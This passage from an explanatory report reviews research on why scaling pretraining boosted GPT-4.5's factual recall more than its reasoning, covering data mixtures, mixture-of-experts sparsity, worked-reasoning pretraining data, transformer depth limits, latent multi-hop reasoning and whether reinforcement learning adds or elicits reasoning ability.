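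Letting a model think before answering should then help too, but Li found that it helped only modestly. Scores rose in 18 of 30 comparisons, by 2.3 points on average across all 30, and the benefit disappeared for the most obscure facts. Facts also benefit from suitable text, because the wording of the training text affects retrieval. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a network that has seen a fact in only one wording may be able to recite the sentence but can almost never use the fact to answer a question.

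### The best model size for knowledge and for code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested directly whether knowledge and reasoning need different inputs. They used programming as a proxy for reasoning because it is easier to define. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within each budget, they trained larger models on fewer tokens to keep total compute the same.

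They then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers on 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. For each dataset and budget, they fitted a curve to the results to find the model size with the lowest loss. They compared this size with the one that Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 gives for the lowest general loss.

Larger models trained on less text than the general rule recommends did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. The researchers saw this pattern in half of the datasets and then confirmed it in the other half.

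The difference might have come from the training text, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85%. The best model size for each skill grew with that skill's share of the text. At equal shares, factual questions still needed a larger model than code did, and their best size grew faster. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. For example, one person's birthday can't be predicted from another's, while many programs follow the same few rules.

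The best model size was the same for both skills when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge-rich material. Changing the text could also improve predictions more than adding compute. Models trained with the smallest compute budget on a mixture with more code predicted code better than models trained with the next budget on the original mixture.

These results support the view that knowledge gains more from parameters and code more from data, but they don't show that either gains from only one. The researchers varied the text only at the smallest compute budget. Their largest budget was about 80,000 times smaller than the estimate for GPT-4.5, and the choice between parameters and data seemed to matter less as budgets grew. Programming also differs from mathematics, where GPT-4.5 trailed o3-mini the most.

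If outside guesses about OpenAI's models are right, GPT-4 had 46 training tokens per active parameter and GPT-4.5 had 19. Based on Roberts and colleagues' results, the lower ratio should favor factual recall over programming, and GPT-4.5 did gain more on SimpleQA than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Adding experts

In a mixture of experts, a developer can add parameters without increasing the computation per token, because each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If facts need parameters and reasoning mostly needs other things, adding experts should improve factual recall more than reasoning.

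In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues added experts to models while keeping the number of parameters in use constant. Performance kept improving on memory tasks but leveled off on reasoning tasks. They also proved that experts below a certain width can't solve some graph problems, no matter how many there are, while a slightly wider ordinary network can.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the view that storing facts takes parameters. A network with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored just 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary network. Li likewise found that a model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses per token.

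Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. Adding experts steadily reduced the pretraining loss and improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores improved up to a point and then fell, even though the pretraining loss kept decreasing.

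The turning point depended on the amount of text. Reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all experts, while factual recall kept improving as the ratio fell. With 125 billion tokens, that ratio gives about 6 billion total parameters. Larger models seem to use the extra parameters to fit their training text more closely without learning methods that carry over to new problems. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering removed the difference.

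Reasoning depended on computation as well as suitable text. When two models had the same pretraining loss, the one that used more parameters per token reasoned better. Models that used more parameters per token also reached a lower pretraining loss before their performance on mathematics declined. Among the largest of these models, those that used a greater share of their experts for each token did best at mathematics. The next explanation, that one pass through the network allows too few steps, focuses on computation.

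OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts. If it is, its total parameter count would exceed the outside guess of 1.4 trillion, and its ratio of tokens to parameters would fall below 19. That would put it past the turning point in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. But GPT-4.5 solved many more AIME problems than GPT-4o, so nothing suggests that extra size harmed its mathematics.

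### Reasoning over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph records facts as links between things, such as "Paris – capital of – France". Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on such links and tested them on missing links that followed from the rest. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models had to choose the right ending for each missing link from ten options, without writing out any steps.

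One of the graphs came from Freebase, a real database, and contained about 14,500 entities and 310,000 links. Larger models always fitted the training links better, but after long training, loss on the missing links was lowest for medium-sized models and higher for larger ones.

Wang and colleagues show that a larger model can still match the best result if training stops early enough, and that it gets worse only when long training makes it overfit. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters bring no benefit, because the best achievable score depends on the graph. Adding more links that follow from others raised accuracy at first, which fits the idea that a model learns rules from text that applies them.

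The smallest model that reached the best score needed about 124 parameters per bit of graph search entropy, the researchers' measure of the uncertainty in a random walk through the graph. That is 0.008 bits per parameter, 250 times less than Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits, though the ratio is not an exact comparison because the two studies measure different kinds of information. It does suggest that reasoning without written steps takes many parameters, which conflicts with a simple version of the view in which only facts need them. A weaker version still holds, since extra size stopped improving reasoning once the network could handle the graph.

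### Worked reasoning in the pretraining text

The second half of the view is that models need suitable text to learn to reason. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each document in a sample of the pretraining text had influenced given answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For mathematics problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, often because they set out a method, for example as a formula or as code. The estimates are approximate, but the result explains how one good document can help with many problems, while each fact needs a document of its own.

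In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) varied only the training text. They trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model received only general text, which included mathematics and code. For the others, the researchers replaced a fifth of that text with questions and worked answers, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. One of these models received a large and varied collection, another a smaller set of long solutions written by strong models, and the last a combination of both.

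The table compares the first model with the one trained on the combined collection. All scores are percentages. For the last three rows, both models had also gone through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Test | General text only | One-fifth worked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, base model | 47.2 | 72.4 |
| Code, base model | 40.9 | 52.6 |
| Science and general exams, base model | 47.1 | 54.5 |
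| Common sense and reading, base model | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2024, after later training | 12.3 | 45.2 |
| AIME 2025, after later training | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| GPQA, after later training | 28.2 | 31.7 |

With no extra parameters or pretraining compute, the base model gained 25 points in mathematics but only about one point on common sense and reading. This is nearly the reverse of what people saw in GPT-4.5. The researchers did not include a test of factual recall such as SimpleQA, which would have shown whether the worked answers displaced facts.

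Doubling the first model's fine-tuning raised its average from 26.6% to 34.0%. That was still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained on worked answers, though the difference came mostly from programming. The model trained on the combined collection reached 51.0%.

Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the tests. The worked answers resemble benchmark questions in form, and a few may be close copies. The advantage was 33 points on the 2024 AIME and a smaller but still substantial 18 points on the 2025 AIME, which could mean that some of the older problems were in the training data.

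Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, asked how much of the text should consist of worked reasoning. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the share of worked mathematical solutions, with general mathematical web text making up the rest. They then measured the loss on GSM8K solutions:

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
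|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The best share of worked solutions in the training text was around 20%, and by 50% almost all of the benefit was gone. The collection held only 277 million tokens, so the model trained on nothing else went through it about 36 times and overfitted. A larger collection might shift the best share upwards. For the same total number of worked solutions, the loss was lowest when they were included from the start and highest when they all came in the last fifth of training.

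Huang and colleagues also studied why models need plain facts alongside worked reasoning. In an artificial world of entities and relations, they showed a small network every fact on its own but used only some of them in chains of reasoning. They then tested it on chains that included the other facts. A mixture of single facts and chains did better than either alone. For a simplified network they derived the best weight for single facts in the training loss:

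β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L × (1 − q)

Here L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in one. When q is 30%, the best weight for single facts is 54% with two-step chains and 60% with four-step chains. The weight rises because each longer chain uses more of the training budget. A model learns facts and reasoning from different kinds of text, and it needs both kinds to reason well.

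### Loss and efficiency figures from 2026

Recent large models can also differ in their loss on reasoning when their loss on other text does not differ. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares base models from several developers on private or recent text. It measures loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better), which allows for differences in how models split text into tokens.

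| Text | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Recent research papers | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| Worked reasoning on new mathematics problems | 0.619 | 0.678 |

The two models are nearly level on code and papers, but Nemotron's loss on mathematical reasoning is 9% lower (0.619 versus 0.678). Magic, a company that develops coding models, ran the same test on its own models at several levels of compute. Judging by those results, a single recipe would need roughly five times the compute to improve that much.

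Differences in pretraining text are a likely cause. Huang and colleagues mention that NVIDIA included question-and-answer examples in the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano, another model in the same series. If NVIDIA did the same for Ultra, the result is what this view predicts. However, Magic had another model, Kimi K3, write the reasoning and kept only the solutions with correct answers. A base model trained on a lot of similar model-written text would predict these solutions better even if it could not solve more problems. Scores for solving the problems would be more convincing evidence.

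Magic chooses its text with such trade-offs in mind. It prioritizes programming and AI research over local news, sports and facts about notable people.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the overall contribution of better text. They trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and public bodies of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better text had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

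Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about 25 million times less than the estimate for GPT-4.5. They warn that careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have room for poor text as well as good. Their ten tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice, and combined into a single score. The result shows that training text deserves as much attention as model size, at least in small models, but not that better text helps reasoning more than factual recall.

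### A limit that better text can remove

This view is consistent with one form of the imitation ceiling, which holds that models reason poorly because people leave out most of their working when they write. On both views, a larger run on the same kind of text will add facts faster than it improves multi-step reasoning. But the ceiling view holds that a developer has to go beyond imitation to overcome this limit, usually with reinforcement learning, whereas on this view the developer only has to change what the model imitates. The 25-point gain in Akter and colleagues' base model is direct evidence that changing the text can work.

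Defenders of the ceiling can reply that much of the new text in that experiment consisted of long solutions written by strong models, so pretraining on them may simply pass on what another model learned by trial and error. An experiment comparing worked solutions written only by people with an equal amount written by models would show how much the source matters.

The timing of GPT-4.5 makes either account plausible. Epoch AI estimates that its training ended around September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Model-written reasoning was therefore much scarcer than it became later. OpenAI has not said how much worked reasoning GPT-4.5's pretraining text contained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether better text would have brought its mathematics closer to o3-mini's.

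## The view that one pass through the network allows too few steps

A fourth explanation is that a network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence when it produces a token. It produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Looking up a fact takes few layers, but a chain of inferences takes many because each inference depends on the result of the one before. Larger pretraining runs add many parameters but few layers, so on this view they should improve recall more than multi-step reasoning.

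### Layers and dependent steps

Most language models today are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. For each input token, a transformer holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, that encodes what the token means in context. Each layer updates all the representations at once, first bringing in information from earlier tokens (attention) and then processing each representation separately. The model predicts the next token from the final token's representation after the last layer.

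An operation that depends on another's result has to run in a later layer, so a network with 80 layers can perform only about 80 dependent steps in sequence before each token, however wide its layers are. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes this computation wider but never deeper. The network can add depth only by writing a token and taking it back in as input.

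A model's depth grows much more slowly than its parameter count. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) lists 80 layers for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 32 for Llama 3 8B, so almost nine times the parameters came with only 2.5 times the layers. One outside guess is that GPT-4.5 has five times GPT-4's parameters. If that is right and OpenAI followed the same pattern, GPT-4.5 would have about twice as many layers. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model adds no depth, because the experts in a layer run in parallel.

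### How the second lookup can come too late

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that the question describes without naming. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 prompts of this kind. They discarded any that a model could complete by a shortcut, such as when it still answered "Yoko Ono" to the shortened prompt "The spouse of Imagine is".

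They then traced the two lookups through the layers. To see what a representation encoded, they copied it into another prompt that makes the model name and describe a thing, and noted the first layer whose representation made the model name Lennon or Ono. They also blocked the flow of information from "Imagine" to the last word of the prompt, seven layers at a time, to see at which layers this changed the answer. The table shows the average layers for Llama 3 8B. In the failures, the model got both facts right separately but got the combined question wrong.

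| Stage | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" first encodes the performer (Lennon) | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The last word first encodes the spouse (Ono) | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model succeeds, it identifies Lennon, passes the information on and then finds Ono. When it fails, information tends to reach the last word before the model has identified Lennon. The second lookup then starts late, and the later layers may not hold the fact it needs, because a network stores facts in the parameters of particular layers. If only the early layers hold the fact about Lennon's marriage, a network that identifies him at layer 12 can't return to those layers to retrieve it.

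These averages cover many different questions, and the method could recover the performer's name from the representation in only 46% of them. Llama 2 13B doesn't show the same reversal. A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Biran and colleagues took a representation from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the pass continue, which gave the model a second run through some of its layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck.

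Their figures also suggest that adding layers doesn't add lookups in proportion. When Llama 3 70B answered correctly, it first encoded the performer at layer 27 of 80 on average, or 34% of the way through. The 8-billion-parameter model did so 28% of the way through. The larger network seems to have spread the same lookup over more layers.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The theory of computation gives this account a mathematical basis. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which problems a transformer can solve as its input grows while its number of layers stays the same. The answer depends on how many intermediate tokens it writes first:

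| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those in L, the class that a computer with very little working memory can solve |
| About n | All those that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

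A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and updates a single state after each, as a turnstile switches between locked and unlocked. A transformer that answers immediately, without writing intermediate steps, can't simulate every such machine on long inputs. If it writes down the state after each symbol, each forward pass only has to make one update. Such a transformer also can't decide in general whether a route exists between two points in a large network of one-way streets, but about n² written steps are enough for an input of length n.

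The limits on transformers without written steps depend on conjectures in complexity theory, including that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which contains the finite-state problems. They also assume that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and small changes to the standard design. They show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

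The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed length, a deep enough network can solve the problem in one pass. The theory therefore can't predict how many steps GPT-4.5 could carry out before failing.

He and colleagues extended this work to trained models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, regardless of its training.

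They tested this on a puzzle in which a network reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and must give the overall result. There are 60 possible results, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. On long lists, a circuit of fixed depth can do no better than guess, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Small networks that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128, but dropped to chance accuracy when the researchers erased those notes. Networks that wrote nothing solved only short lists, though deeper ones could solve longer lists.

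A network could in principle combine 128 rearrangements in only seven rounds, by combining neighboring ones in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This shortcut doesn't work for a chain of lookups, because a model can't look up the performer's wife until it knows who the performer is.

The researchers also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. The models evidently depend on what they write. But nobody knows the ceiling for these tests, so the drop can't be attributed to depth alone. A model trained to answer after a long chain of thought may also do badly without one because the situation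 is unfamiliar.

### Accuracy on single facts and combined questions

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) recount in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that accuracy rose faster with model size on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink.

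Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three Llama 2 models, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they checked whether naming "Superstition" made the network's internal representation point more strongly to Stevie Wonder than naming a different song did. To test the second, they slightly strengthened the representation of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% in both tests, and the table shows the result at the best layer.

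| Model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 61% |

The first hop improved with size and the second did not, which is a small-scale version of the contrast in GPT-4.5. However, the measurements are indirect because they examine one layer at a time and only the first token of a name, so they may miss other routes to the answer. They also don't measure how often the models answered correctly.

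Later results on accuracy are more favorable to scale. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave newer models ten examples and asked for immediate answers to questions such as what year a given book's author was born. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter model. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The benefit of size shrank steadily, and the gap did not narrow between the 70-billion and 405-billion Llama models. With only 100 questions per task, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

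Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that a correct answer doesn't always involve two lookups. When a 3-billion-parameter model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite showed up in its middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. A model can get some two-hop questions right without the extra depth, so accuracy on such questions is an imperfect measure of sequential reasoning.

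Other failures don't seem to come from a shortage of layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. It found that the models couldn't combine two invented facts in one pass but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, even though they had the same number of layers in both cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models succeed when the second fact follows the patterns they saw in training and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts.

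How a model learned a fact therefore matters, as well as how deep the network is. Later layers may hold a usable copy of a fact only if the training text often used it as the second step of an inference. If so, better text would fix some failures that seem to be caused by the architecture. The graph experiments by Wang and colleagues are also evidence that depth is not the only limit. Their larger models had more and wider layers, but reasoning without written steps still stopped improving beyond a certain size.

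### Frontier models without written steps

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested much stronger models on harder questions. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (radon, number 86). The models had to reply with the answer alone. Greenblatt chose questions that a model was unlikely to have memorized and for which guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason first, so missing knowledge explains few of the failures without reasoning.

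In some runs, the prompt ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

Filler gives the network more positions to work at but no more depth, because its content is fixed in advance and the network processes all of it in parallel. This doesn't contradict the theorem of He and colleagues, since a deep network may easily be able to do two or three lookups in one pass.

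All the models scored at or near chance with four lookups. Gemini's score with filler at three lookups was about 57% of its score at two, and the same proportional drop again would have left it at about 19% at four. The actual drop was sharper, as one would expect if the network ran out of layers, but the questions were not very varied and the longer ones may have been harder in other ways.

A related pair of tests measured how much one more dependent step lowers accuracy. In the easier test, the model had to add two numbers it recalled, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). A network can look up both at the same time. In the harder test, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is known. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the easier test and 7.3% on the harder one, and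 Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

However, the number of lookups a model can do in one pass varies. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-step ones. Finding a fact in a table apparently takes fewer layers than recalling it from the parameters.

These results overturn the stronger conclusions that people drew from the early work. Models can combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, and the best ones have become much better at it. But the results don't show that larger pretraining runs caused the improvement, since more than two years of other changes separate GPT-4 from Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The Gemini figures may be too high, because users can't switch off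 that model's reasoning and Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround. He put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%.

He had run a similar test on mathematics in December 2025, with about 900 fairly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer immediately, 51% with filler, and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The network had the same layers and the same knowledge each time, so almost all of the improvement came from the reasoning it wrote.

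### GPT-4.5 could write out its steps

The main objection to this view is that GPT-4.5 didn't have to answer in one pass. It had no reasoning training, but it could work through a problem in its reply, as chat models usually do in mathematics. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that writes enough steps can solve any problem in P, so the number of layers alone would not keep GPT-4.5 from solving AIME problems. GPT-4.5 still scored far below o3-mini, a smaller model that is unlikely to have more layers.

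The number of tokens a model writes can easily matter more than its depth. A hypothetical 100-layer network that writes a 500-token solution can perform up to 50,000 layers of sequential computation, while a 50-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 500,000. The limit on a single pass therefore explains weak immediate answers much better than it explains weak written solutions.

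Defenders of the view can reply that writing useful steps is a skill, and that models learn it poorly from ordinary text. Every written step still has to come out of a forward pass, so a solution succeeds only if each step is small enough for a pass to compute. For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. When the model had to answer at once, it was wrong in all 128 attempts. The problem can be written out as three easy steps: Euler died at 76, 76 plus 6 is 82, and element 82 is lead.

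Human text rarely contains steps small enough for one pass through the network, because writers leave out most of their working. A model that imitates a finished proof has to make the same jumps within a few forward passes. The depth limit would then weaken written solutions too, because the model would keep attempting steps that are too large, though reasoning training can correct this.

Some evidence supports this reply. Akter and colleagues improved a base model's mathematics by adding worked answers to its training text, without adding layers. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the compositionality gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini. However, the ordinary models had to answer at once, while the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens first. The comparisons therefore confirm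 that written steps help, but they don't test whether ordinary models write worse steps than reasoning models do.

The fixed number of layers explains why a model needs written steps for mathematics but hardly needs them for recall, but not why GPT-4.5's steps were less useful than o3-mini's. That difference has to come from training. GPT-4.5 may have lacked the skill to write useful steps, or it may have had the skill and seldom used it.

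## The view that larger models hold reasoning ability that later training brings out

A fifth explanation is that larger pretraining runs do deepen reasoning, but models don't show much of the new ability until later training gets them to use it, a step researchers call elicitation. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training, so its scores measure how well it reasoned by default, not how well it could have learned to reason. On this view, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differed in training as well as size, because only the smaller o3-mini had been trained to reason.

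### Knowledge as a foundation for reasoning

Mark Chen of OpenAI gave a modest version of this view when GPT-4.5 came out. He told The Decoder that "you need knowledge in order to build reasoning on top of" and that a model can't learn to reason from scratch. Chow and Gross-Whitaker quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers had scaled models up because earlier ones weren't smart enough to benefit from reinforcement learning with human feedback.

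The mechanics of reasoning training give some support to this view. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem and notes that a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same score. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 2% chance of solving it at least once in 16, while one that solves it once in ten has about an 81% chance. Better pretraining can therefore make a problem useful for training even if the model still usually gets it wrong.

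Some researchers go further and claim that pretraining sets an upper limit, so reasoning training can only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their main evidence is how well base models perform when given many attempts at the same problem.

### Base models given many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that a test has two problems and that reasoning training makes a model much better at one but makes it forget how to solve the other:

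| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the ordinary score but halved the number of problems the model can solve given enough attempts. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

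Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reasoning training, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of training.

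| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what reasoning training can achieve.

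Lucky guesses inflate such scores. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts in this test, would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one valid chain of thought. The programming results are better evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

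The decline in pass@256 is less general than it appears in the table. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. For all six, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the base model had far more ability than any of them brought out.

These results support the elicitation account by showing that a model that scores low on one attempt may be able to solve many more problems when given more attempts. GPT-4.5's AIME score might also understate what it can solve, though OpenAI has not published its pass@256. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, also had a great deal of unused ability, so a model evidently doesn't need a large pretraining run to have it.

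Yue and colleagues also tested a model of the same size trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit they found doesn't come from the number of parameters.

### How much reasoning training changes

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests how a small change in behavior can produce a large gain. On 120 AIME problems, a base model with 4 billion parameters scored 10.0% and its trained counterpart scored 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain, which implies a score of about 18.4%.

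The base model could thus generate most of a solution once something else made a few of the choices, though it would not usually have made those choices itself. Making it favor its own most likely continuations more strongly did not consistently reproduce the gain. The mixed procedure also achieved a higher pass@256 than the trained model, whose solutions had become repetitive. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the trained model used 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

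*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that reasoning training changes little inside the network. The study found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a form of this training, improved results by changing the probabilities of a model's outputs rather than how the network internally represents arithmetic errors.

Other studies found abilities in trained models that the base model seemed to lack. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others became unsolvable, so the overall score did not show the gains. Chance could explain some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 in a row. Chance less easily explains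 the result of a second experiment, in which training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports higher pass@256 scores for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gives the model guidance from a teacher on them. The new abilities may therefore have come from the teacher, as in the experiment with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rather than from the model's own trial and error.

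Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, which gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model unusually long reasoning training, about 16,000 hours of chip time. ProRL's developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Studies that rely on short training runs may therefore underestimate what reasoning training can add.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reasoning training makes a model better at simple subtasks it can already solve, which lets it build long solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each step right 20% of the time. It would solve the whole problem in 0.03% of attempts, so it would probably fail every attempt in a test that allows 256. If training raises the success rate on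 each step to 90%, the model would solve the problem 59% of the time, which would look like a new ability in that test. But with 10,000 attempts, the base model would have had a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the effect of later training depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. Later training mostly improves reliability on tasks the model sometimes solves, and may add something new at the limit of its ability. Pretraining is still important because it determines where that limit is, but the limit isn't fixed.

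### Chess models from pretraining to reasoning training

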